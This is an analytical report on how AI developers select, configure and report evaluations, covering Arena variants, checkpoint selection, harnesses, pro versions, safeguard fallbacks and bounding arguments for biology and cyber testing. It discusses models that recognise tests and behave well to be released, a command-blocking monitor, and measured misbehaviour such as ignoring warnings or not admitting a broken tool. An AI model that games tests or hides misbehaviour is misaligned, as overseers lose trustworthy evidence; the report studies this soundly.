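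### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena also ranked a variant that differed from the released model. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. Its announcement praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". A few days later, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both statements on his blog.

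The version that scored 1417 wasn't the one people could download. Meta had disclosed in fine print that the scored version was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database. LMArena released more than 2,000 of that version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them older models. The article also quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

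In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, and the variant's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

The formula for the best of $k$ doesn't cover this case. Meta had tuned the variant to please voters, so its high score may have been accurate for that variant, and more votes would only have made it more precise. A reader who wanted to know how the downloadable model performed needed a test of that model.

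### Training until the tests pass

A developer can also use test results to change the model. A critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 argued that this makes a pass weaker evidence. On the critic's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots, used the results to guide training, and in effect stopped when enough of the results were good, so whatever it released was bound to pass.

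The critic had two kinds of unsafe model in mind. One has learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover but still misbehaves elsewhere. The other recognises that it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released. Repeated testing makes the first kind more likely to pass. The second could pass at the first attempt, so limiting the number of attempts wouldn't catch it.

The effect of repetition is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If a faulty checkpoint has a probability $q$ of passing by luck, and the developer makes up to $k$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one pass is

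$$1-(1-q)^k$$

A faulty checkpoint that passes each attempt with probability $q=0.1$ has a 65% chance of passing at least once in $k=10$ independent attempts. Suppose a sound checkpoint passes each attempt 90% of the time, and a reader initially considers a checkpoint equally likely to be sound or faulty. A pass on a single planned attempt raises the reader's confidence that the checkpoint is sound to 90%. If the reader knows only that it passed at least once in ten attempts, that confidence rises to just 61%, because a faulty checkpoint would probably have passed as well.

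The calculation assumes that $q$ stays the same, that the attempts are independent and that training between them doesn't fix the fault. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail the same questions, so a lucky pass is less likely than calculated. Training on the test's own cases raises $q$ without fixing the fault. Training can also fix the fault, in which case the model deserves to pass.

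Anthropic employees who had worked on the card's alignment assessment disputed the description. They said they hadn't iterated very hard against the assessment, and that in much of the testing, testers changed their attacks as they went. They also said that when they had used one evaluation heavily in training, they relied more on others. Their best reply was that testing early snapshots adds evidence, because a model with hidden bad aims would very likely have revealed them at some point during training.

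That reply is more convincing for a model that gradually learns to deceive than for one that has merely learned the tested cases. One of the employees conceded that adaptive testing still has the same problem, since a developer could keep training until its best testers found nothing. Another said they hadn't deliberately held back any evaluation until the end. They also stressed that they had not offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe.

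### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to name the checkpoint before testing it. With $k=1$ there is no selection bias, and the developer needs no extra questions. But the developer can no longer pick a better checkpoint, and a danger test is less cautious without the maximum score across checkpoints. The commitment is also hard to keep, because a developer whose named checkpoint does badly will want to train it further and name another. Outsiders won't know about the first unless the developer recorded its choice publicly.

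A developer can choose checkpoints freely if it reports the winner's score on a held-out test. For example, it can pick the best of ten checkpoints on one set of 200 questions and then test the winner on 200 new ones. In the earlier example, the winner would average about 65% on the first set and 60% on the second. On Chatbot Arena, fresh votes serve the same purpose. If the developer retrains the model in response to a bad result, however, the held-out test has started to guide training. The developer then needs new questions, which are expensive for a long cyberattack exercise or a trial with human participants.

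Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces noise instead of removing selection. Heineman and colleagues used it to predict from small models which training data would work best for larger ones. On the average of their 30 benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when they averaged the checkpoints of both the small and the large models. For $m$ equally good checkpoints that share questions, the variance of the average is

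$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging the scores of ten checkpoints reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to about 2.6. Adding more checkpoints hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. The average is more useful to a developer comparing training methods than to a customer, who gets only one checkpoint. It could also hide a dangerous checkpoint among nine harmless ones.

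Publishing $k$ and all the scores lets readers correct for selection without restricting the developer's choice. Readers can estimate the noise from the spread of the scores and multiply it by $c(k)$, or use the maximum if they are worried about danger. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every variant's score on Chatbot Arena and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider. The order of results is also useful. In the example with 90% and 10% pass rates, a failure followed by a pass returns the reader to even odds, unless the developer can show that it fixed something in between.

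A held-out test of the released checkpoint is probably the best of these remedies for a claim about ordinary performance, if the developer has the resources to run one. Publishing all the scores takes less work and also suits danger tests, but it depends on the developer counting the tested checkpoints honestly. A developer might run a quick automated test on forty checkpoints, run the full set of tests on six of them and send two to outside testers. Any of those numbers could be reported as $k$, so the developer should give all three.

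## Which configuration stands for the product

Even a fresh test of the released checkpoint doesn't give a product a single score, because the tester still has to decide how much reasoning the model does, what software runs it, how many attempts it gets, which instructions it starts with and which safeguards are on. Some of these settings are available to every customer and others to almost nobody, so an accurate score may still describe a configuration most readers can't use.

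### Reasoning effort

A model usually takes longer and scores better at higher effort, and API customers can generally choose the effort setting. A high-effort score is therefore good evidence of what customers can get from a model, though perhaps not of what they get by default.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch post of September 2026, reports the highest score the model reached at any effort setting. One score may come from high effort and the next from max, and the tables don't give the setting for each, so they are hard to read as a description of one product. A customer has to pick a setting before knowing which will do best.

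Maximum scores can also mislead a buyer comparing two models. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol's best result is 30.3% and the newer GPT-6 Sol's is 22.1%. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol does better when both models write a similar amount. The older model reached its maximum by using far more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which API customers pay for. A buyer with a fixed budget might well prefer GPT-6 Sol on this test. Someone assessing danger should look at the 30.3%, since an attacker may be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

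A score is more useful when the developer also reports how long each task takes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes as the game goes on. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra at six levels of effort in each:

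| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

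The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both run at max effort, 45.1 at high and 80.5 at low. It varies this much because effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them in the Provider Adapter, where all six scores lie within 3.2 points of one another. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and max effort cost less and scored higher than every lower setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain either result.

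ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives them all the same minimal interface, which favours no provider. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the context-management features its own developer designed for it. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now distinguishes the two.

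OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test five weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use them too.

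The Provider Adapter result better reflects what developers can build with Astra if they turn on the same settings, which are available to API customers. But that doesn't justify comparing results from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own API harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the two scores without the caveat. When both models run in the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

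Those 55 points may not be the right measure of the improvement either, since Sol would also gain from a better harness. Its rise of 25 points on the public games suggests the gain could be large. A reader would need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same private games to separate the model's contribution from the harness's in both orders, as with Marlow 2.

OpenAI itself prefers a common harness when it compares the safety of different companies' models. To test for misaligned behaviour during computer use, it ran every model in a generic harness without protections that Codex users normally have. Bad outcomes occurred in 2.4% of cases with Astra, 9.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then added Auto-review, in which a separate model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones, and the rate fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The figures without Auto-review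 are better for comparing the models. Those with it are closer to what Codex users experience, so a reader who saw only the first set would think that switching from Sol to Astra reduces risk in the product far more than it probably does.

### Parallel attempts and the "pro" versions

A developer can also use more computation by running several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, as gpt-5-thinking with a setting for parallel computation. OpenAI has since sold other "pro" versions, including GPT-6 Astra Pro, which it includes only in its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

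Extra attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes solves. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, four independent attempts would have solved 96% ($1-0.441^4$). Sol solved 68.7% within four attempts, so it probably could not solve many of the tasks it failed once. Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

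A product that makes four attempts and returns one answer can't do better than those second figures, and it will do worse if it sometimes picks a wrong answer over a right one. Success within four attempts is the relevant number for an attacker who can check each attempt by running it, but someone asking a biology question often has no such check.

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only. They had noticed the gap after they accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected, and they could find no published safety results for it.

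They later corrected the post to say that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, and that OpenAI had been treating such versions this way since o3-pro. A commenter suggested that OpenAI might justify the practice by arguing that its safety tests of the underlying model should already allow for people who build malicious software around it. The post kept its main complaint, because the whole system is more capable than the model alone and OpenAI sells it as a separate model at a much higher price.

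The commenter's defence works better for refusals than for knowledge. If a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, sixteen attempts give about a 28% chance that it complies at least once ($1-0.98^{16}$). But anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask sixteen times, so a pro version adds little to what a persistent attacker already has. For technical questions, a pro version may also choose the best of sixteen answers, which a novice may not be able to do. Tests of the underlying model capture this advantage only if the testers also gave it many attempts and a good way of choosing among them.

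OpenAI's practice has been a compromise. For GPT-5, it treated the safety results of gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies for the pro version and didn't rerun the tests, except in biology, as one of the post's authors acknowledged in the comments. It tested gpt-5-thinking-pro there because parallel computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold for High capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) follows the same general rule and adds separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro where OpenAI judges that the Pro setting could materially change the risk.

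*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the GPT-5 release, makes the stricter argument that OpenAI should run its dangerous-capability tests only on the pro version, unless a test is under time pressure. That would be the natural choice for a bounding case, though it costs more. OpenAI's rule seems reasonable when the ordinary model is far below a threshold, since extra attempts would have to raise the score a lot to cross it. Near the threshold, the developer needs a result from the pro version, and readers need to know which tests the developer ran on that version.

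### Instructions that come with the product

System prompts are easy to change and overlook. For FrontierCode, a difficult coding test, OpenAI gave Astra a system message similar to part of the one it uses in Codex. The message included instructions to avoid creating excessive test files and to follow the conventions of the code being edited. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, almost the same as Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.5%. OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra, so part of Astra's lead over Sol may come from the instructions. But OpenAI printed the text in a footnote, so any API customer can copy it.

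When a company uses a system prompt only in its own chat product, results obtained with that prompt apply to that product and may not hold for the API. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic says that updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai chat product largely fixed these problems, and that it is working on them in training for future releases. The result with the new prompt is the relevant one for someone using claude.ai. A company building its own counselling app on the API should assume it lacks that protection and look for the result without the prompt.

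### One set of weights, sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. It released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Anthropic calls that version Fable 5 in one part of its launch post and Mythos 5 in another, so the name alone doesn't identify the configuration.

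The extra safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. When they flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to the same fallback. A benchmark run through the API can therefore give a worse result than the same questions typed into the app, even though the model name is the same.

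Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. If a share $f$ of tasks falls back, and those tasks are about as hard as the rest, Fable's score is roughly

$$s_{\text{Fable}}=(1-f)\,s_{\text{Mythos}}+f\,s_{\text{Opus 4.8}}$$

If Mythos hypothetically scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 60%, a fallback share of 5% would lower Fable's score by one point. Fable's average fallback share is under 5%, but the share varies greatly by subject. Anthropic set up Fable to hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biologist could get close to 60% for much of the working day and would find the average almost useless.

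In cybersecurity, the same weights produced three different results. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5 with fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handled most of the work. For a chart in the launch post, Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable made no progress. Nobody tried to get round the classifiers in that test, so it is evidence only that they recognise ordinary attack requests. A customer using the app would get help from Opus 4.8 instead of being blocked.

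Anthropic chose which product to report for each test. It used Mythos 5 to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to show what the public would get, and said it had labelled the choice throughout the system card. Two days after publication, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from max to high. Such small errors are easy to make when one set of weights has two names and several effort settings.

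For biological weapons, Anthropic ran its most demanding automated tests on the final Mythos 5. Testing the version without Fable's safeguards makes sense because Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of accessing its capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Expert red teaming and the uplift trials used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic called "earlier (but representative)". Anthropic hadn't directly compared that snapshot with the final model but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, so "representative" was a prediction. A direct comparison on even one test would have made it more convincing.

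By June 11, two days after release, Anthropic had replaced the first version of its safeguard against accelerating AI development with a classifier that falls back to an Opus model, as the other classifiers do. Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card, but the launch post covers the other classifiers and doesn't mention it. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the first version as no longer relevant. Anyone who had tested Fable on AI research tasks on the first day might have measured behaviour that customers could no longer get by the end of the week, even though the weights and the product name had stayed the same.

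Fallbacks and refusals also make Fable hard for outsiders to test. When OpenAI compared Astra with its competitors, it left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations, it let Claude Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, and reported the combined score of 58.1% as Fable 5.1's. On ExploitGym, the "Fable" scores came from Mythos, which most readers can't buy. These scores appear in one column of OpenAI's table, and OpenAI explains them in footnotes. Each choice is defensible, but anyone who copies the column without the footnotes will attribute to Fable some abilities that its safeguards are meant to block.

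### Retesting Astra as an always-on agent

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about a new product, dots, to Astra's system card. Dots are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, that handle recurring work and follow up by email or in chat. They run on Astra, but with a new harness and a time budget that guides how long they work. OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests with simulated budgets from 4 minutes to a year, and ran others in the dots harness.

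Most results changed little. Astra ignored warnings against an action in 17.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs with a time budget. The lowest figure came from the one-year budget, where OpenAI cautions that the model may have been less engaged with the task. In another test, Astra had to admit that its search tool was broken. It failed to do so in 1.6% of runs at maximum effort and in 2.5% to 3.3% with a time budget. The rate stayed low, although it may have doubled at some budgets.

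OpenAI also compared how often Astra misbehaved during realistic office work in the dots and Codex harnesses. Severe misalignment was slightly less common in dots, at 0.84%. Each product had its own policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and the dots harness gave that policy higher priority, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness. This may not matter to a customer choosing between the two products, because the policy comes with the product.

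Some risks hardly arise in the older tests. A dot may take on one task after another in the same workspace, and permission for the first doesn't necessarily extend to the last. OpenAI tested this by placing either five or ten tasks between the first and the last. It found no severe breaches, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. Rerunning Astra's original tests in the new harness would probably have missed this, since the problem grows with the length of the work.

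OpenAI applied its findings on Astra's dangerous capabilities to dots without new tests. This is easy to accept for cybersecurity, because OpenAI already treats Astra as having reached its Critical level. For biology it treats Astra as High, and applying the same finding to dots assumes that longer work and delegation to subagents wouldn't push the model over the Critical threshold. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, against a threshold of 0.600. That is proportionally closer than its results on the other three Critical tests in OpenAI's summary. OpenAI had tested GPT-5's pro setting on biology because the ordinary version was near a threshold. By the same reasoning, it could have run at least the virus shell test in the dots harness.

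## When one model's results are used for its siblings

OpenAI applied Astra's results to dots, which run on Astra's weights. Developers also apply one model's results to another model with different weights, usually from a strong model to a weaker or cheaper one. This can save weeks of expert testing. Developers justify it with a bounding argument: if the stronger model is safe enough, its weaker siblings should be too.

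### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose Marlow 2's developer wants to release Marlow 2 Small without the virology tests it ran on checkpoint 40. It could argue as follows:

1. The developer tested checkpoint 40 and judged its risk acceptable.
2. Marlow 2 Small is no more capable than checkpoint 40 in virology.
3. Marlow 2 Small has safeguards that are at least as good.
4. Marlow 2 Small therefore needs less testing.

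The first premise is only as reliable as the original tests. If the developer ran them on an early checkpoint, or on a version that refused most of the questions, the conclusion about Small is weak for the same reason.

The second premise is the hardest to establish, because the direct way to check it is to run the tests the developer wants to skip. Developers normally use a proxy test that takes less work to run. In the chat product, Small solves 39% of the programming tasks and checkpoint 40 solves 63%, so Small is probably the weaker model in general, but this is indirect evidence about virology. The developer sees that the sibling scores no higher than the tested model on the proxy and infers that it would score no higher on the danger test. This inference assumes that the two tests rank models in the same order.

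The order matters less if $A$ is far below the danger threshold $T$. As with o1's earlier checkpoint, the developer then needs only

$$s(A)+\varepsilon<T$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most by which $B$ could plausibly beat $A$ on the danger test after losing to it on the proxy.

The third premise leaves out price and access. Suppose Small completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts and checkpoint 40 in 40%, but an attacker can make twenty attempts with Small for the price of one with checkpoint 40. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, Small succeeds at least once about 64% of the time ($1-0.95^{20}$). The developer should therefore compare what an attacker could do with each model on the same budget, as well as in one attempt.

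### Why GPT-6 Luna skipped the Critical biology tests

In September 2026 OpenAI added two models to the GPT-6 family: GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model yet. OpenAI tests biological capability at two levels. The High-level tests assess whether a model could help a novice create a known threat, and the Critical-level tests whether it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI ran the High-level tests on both new models but the Critical-level tests only on GPT-6 Sol. It decided Luna didn't need them because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test.

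| High-level test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 34.9% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 84.1% or less | 69.2% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 45.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

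The GPT-5.6 Sol column comes from its own system card. For tacit knowledge, OpenAI gives the best score in the GPT-5.6 family, which came from a smaller model, Terra, and counts refusals as correct. On the other three tests, Luna trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 to 9 points, although the virology set had 350 questions in the older card and 322 in the newer one. If the two models were equally able and the tests were independent, Luna would score lower on all four about one time in sixteen. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that Luna is worse at laboratory troubleshooting.

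Refusals could explain part of the gap, since OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna's results on the High-level tests don't include a separate score that counts refusals as correct. For Astra, that adjustment added 7 points on virology and 15 on the unpublished protocols, more than Luna's deficit on either test. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores might rise too, so the adjustment wouldn't necessarily reverse the order. But a model shouldn't be exempted from capability tests because it refuses more, and adjusted scores for both models would rule that out.

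GPT-6 Sol couldn't have used the same exemption because it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on published protocols by 0.9 points, or about one question out of 108. Requiring a lower score on every test is strict, but when two models are close, a very small difference can decide whether the exemption applies.

OpenAI hasn't proved that the models' order on the High-level tests carries over to the Critical ones. The two levels require different skills. Most High-level questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In the Critical test on virus shells, the model gets 5,000 labelled sequences and a Python environment and has to predict how well 1,100 new ones will package. A model that is good at data analysis might do this well even if it knows little about laboratory work.

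### GPT-6 Sol against Astra

The same appendix contains a partial check of that step. With refusals counted as correct, Astra's scores are above GPT-6 Sol's listed scores on all four High-level tests. If OpenAI had used Astra as the reference and applied Luna's rule to those figures, it could have excused GPT-6 Sol from the Critical tests. It ran them anyway:

| Critical-level test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Astra, as reported | Astra, ordinary weights |
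|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Changes to the SHP2 protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 (helpful-only) | 0.42 |
| Mutations in phages and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 (helpful-only) | 13.13 |

GPT-6 Sol did better than Astra on the virus shell and coronavirus tests and worse on the other two. But OpenAI marks none of GPT-6 Sol's values as helpful-only, and GPT-6 Sol beats Astra's ordinary weights on three of the four tests. Some of the gaps are tiny and may be noise. Still, nobody could have worked out this order from the High-level scores. On the phage test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the threshold than either newer model.

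There are other reversals of this kind. Terra is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol but had the family's top score on a tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI suspects is saturated. In SecureBio's testing, Astra scored 61.6% on the World-Class Bio benchmark, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%, even though it had the highest score SecureBio had ever seen on its virology test. Refusals don't directly explain this reversal, because the scores exclude them.

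The fact that none of the models crossed a Critical threshold supports OpenAI's conclusion about Luna better than the order of the models does. To reach a threshold, Luna would have to beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.071 on virus shells, 0.30 on SHP2, 0.32 on coronaviruses or 1.95 on phages. GPT-6 Sol's largest leads over Astra's ordinary weights are 0.006 on virus shells, 0.043 on coronaviruses and 0.23 on phages. One pair of models is a small basis for estimating $\varepsilon$, but the margins Luna would need are several times larger than these unexpected leads. The margin is smallest on virus shells, so running that one test on Luna would have strengthened the case most.

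The bounding argument has more support in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested whether Sol could find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software. Sol couldn't produce a working exploit of critical severity in any standard configuration. OpenAI extended this result to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on proxies such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. These exercises and the test given to Sol both involve attacking software, so the inference from one to the other is more direct than the inference from laboratory troubleshooting to protein prediction.

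OpenAI ran its cyber tests on every member of the GPT-6 family, and the models' ranking varied much less from test to test. Astra, Sol and Luna scored 85.4%, 66.3% and 34.2% on finding vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines, and 31.5%, 5.5% and 0% on exploiting recently disclosed ones. On a test of escaping from protected environments, Astra succeeded on ten of 22 targets, and Sol and Luna on one each. A reader could have used the ranking from any one of these tests to predict the others with few mistakes.

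The premise about safeguards also holds reasonably well for Luna. It has the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, and it handled 98.5% of severe biology requests safely, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a provision for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. That standard is a useful check on the Luna argument because it covers safety as well as capability. Luna seems to meet it on refusals. For Critical biology, the evidence is the margin below GPT-5.6 Sol's thresholds and a ranking from other tests.

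### Anthropic's ceiling models

Anthropic used the same argument for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the ceiling. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with expert red teaming and uplift trials and judged it below the threshold for CB-2, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It limited its weapons tests of Opus 4.8 to automated ones because it judged that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

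Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two measures. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, Opus 4.8 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thought its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also ranked a set of RNA sequences slightly more accurately, with a correlation of 0.786 against Mythos Preview's 0.768. Anthropic then added a measure restricted to the top 5% of sequences, the ones a laboratory would develop. Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 on this measure and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

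Both explanations are plausible, and the new measure has a sensible rationale. But Anthropic examined the results that cast doubt on the ordering more closely than those that supported it. A flawed script or an unhelpful measure could also have hidden a strength of Opus 4.8 on a test it lost. The broader evidence is more reassuring. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science evaluations, tied on one and did better on one.

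The inference from one model to another takes more steps for chemical weapons. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red teaming on Opus 4.8 and considered the risk "bounded" by its findings about Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 was not more capable overall than that model on the biological tests or on an organic chemistry evaluation. OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a good reason to spend more effort on biology, but it is not evidence that biological and chemical abilities rise together.

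Claude Opus 5 was released two months after Opus 4.8, and its ceiling was Claude Mythos 5. This time the automated tests gave little support for ranking Mythos 5 above Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on multimodal virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, and matched or beat it on virus shell packaging in every condition. Opus 5 also had a better median score for designing RNA sequences, one of the measures Anthropic had recently added because it separated new models more clearly. When Anthropic gave the models graded reports from earlier attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most of the RNA measures.

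Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, mainly because of how the two handled open-ended work. It asked each to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One run gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none and went silent for its last eight hours. The model got stuck checking its own work in both runs.

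This is informative about how Opus 5 behaves, but three runs are very few, and Anthropic concedes that it hasn't run these experiments at scale. If the models were equally likely to succeed, a single success in three runs would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Excessive checking is also a habit, which would be easier to work around than a lack of biological knowledge. A skilled user might reduce it with better instructions or a harness that imposes deadlines.

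The decision is also somewhat circular. Anthropic left out expert red teaming and uplift trials because Opus 5 didn't exceed Mythos 5, but those tests are the most likely to show how the models compare in realistic research. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements in research productivity. The case for Opus 5 therefore depends on the human-run tests of Mythos 5, which experts carried out on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A reader has to accept both that the snapshot's results apply to the final Mythos 5 and that they extend from there to Opus 5.

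A more capable sibling doesn't always set an upper limit on a model's risk. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to vetted partners but sells Opus 5 to the public. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as the public Fable 5, except that it lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added two risks that come with general release: a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Those risks depend on where people use the model, so a more capable model with few users can't set an upper limit on them.

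### Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy includes this kind of comparison. The company regularly publishes a Risk Report on the threats, safeguards and overall level of risk across all its models at the time. A new model's system card describes how that model changes the assessment. Anthropic must publish a new analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed; otherwise, a new analysis is optional.

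A joint report makes sense for risks that come from the whole model family. An attacker could use whichever Claude model has the weakest safeguards for a given step, and separate reports might not cover that risk. A joint report also saves Anthropic from repeating a long account of its security for every release.

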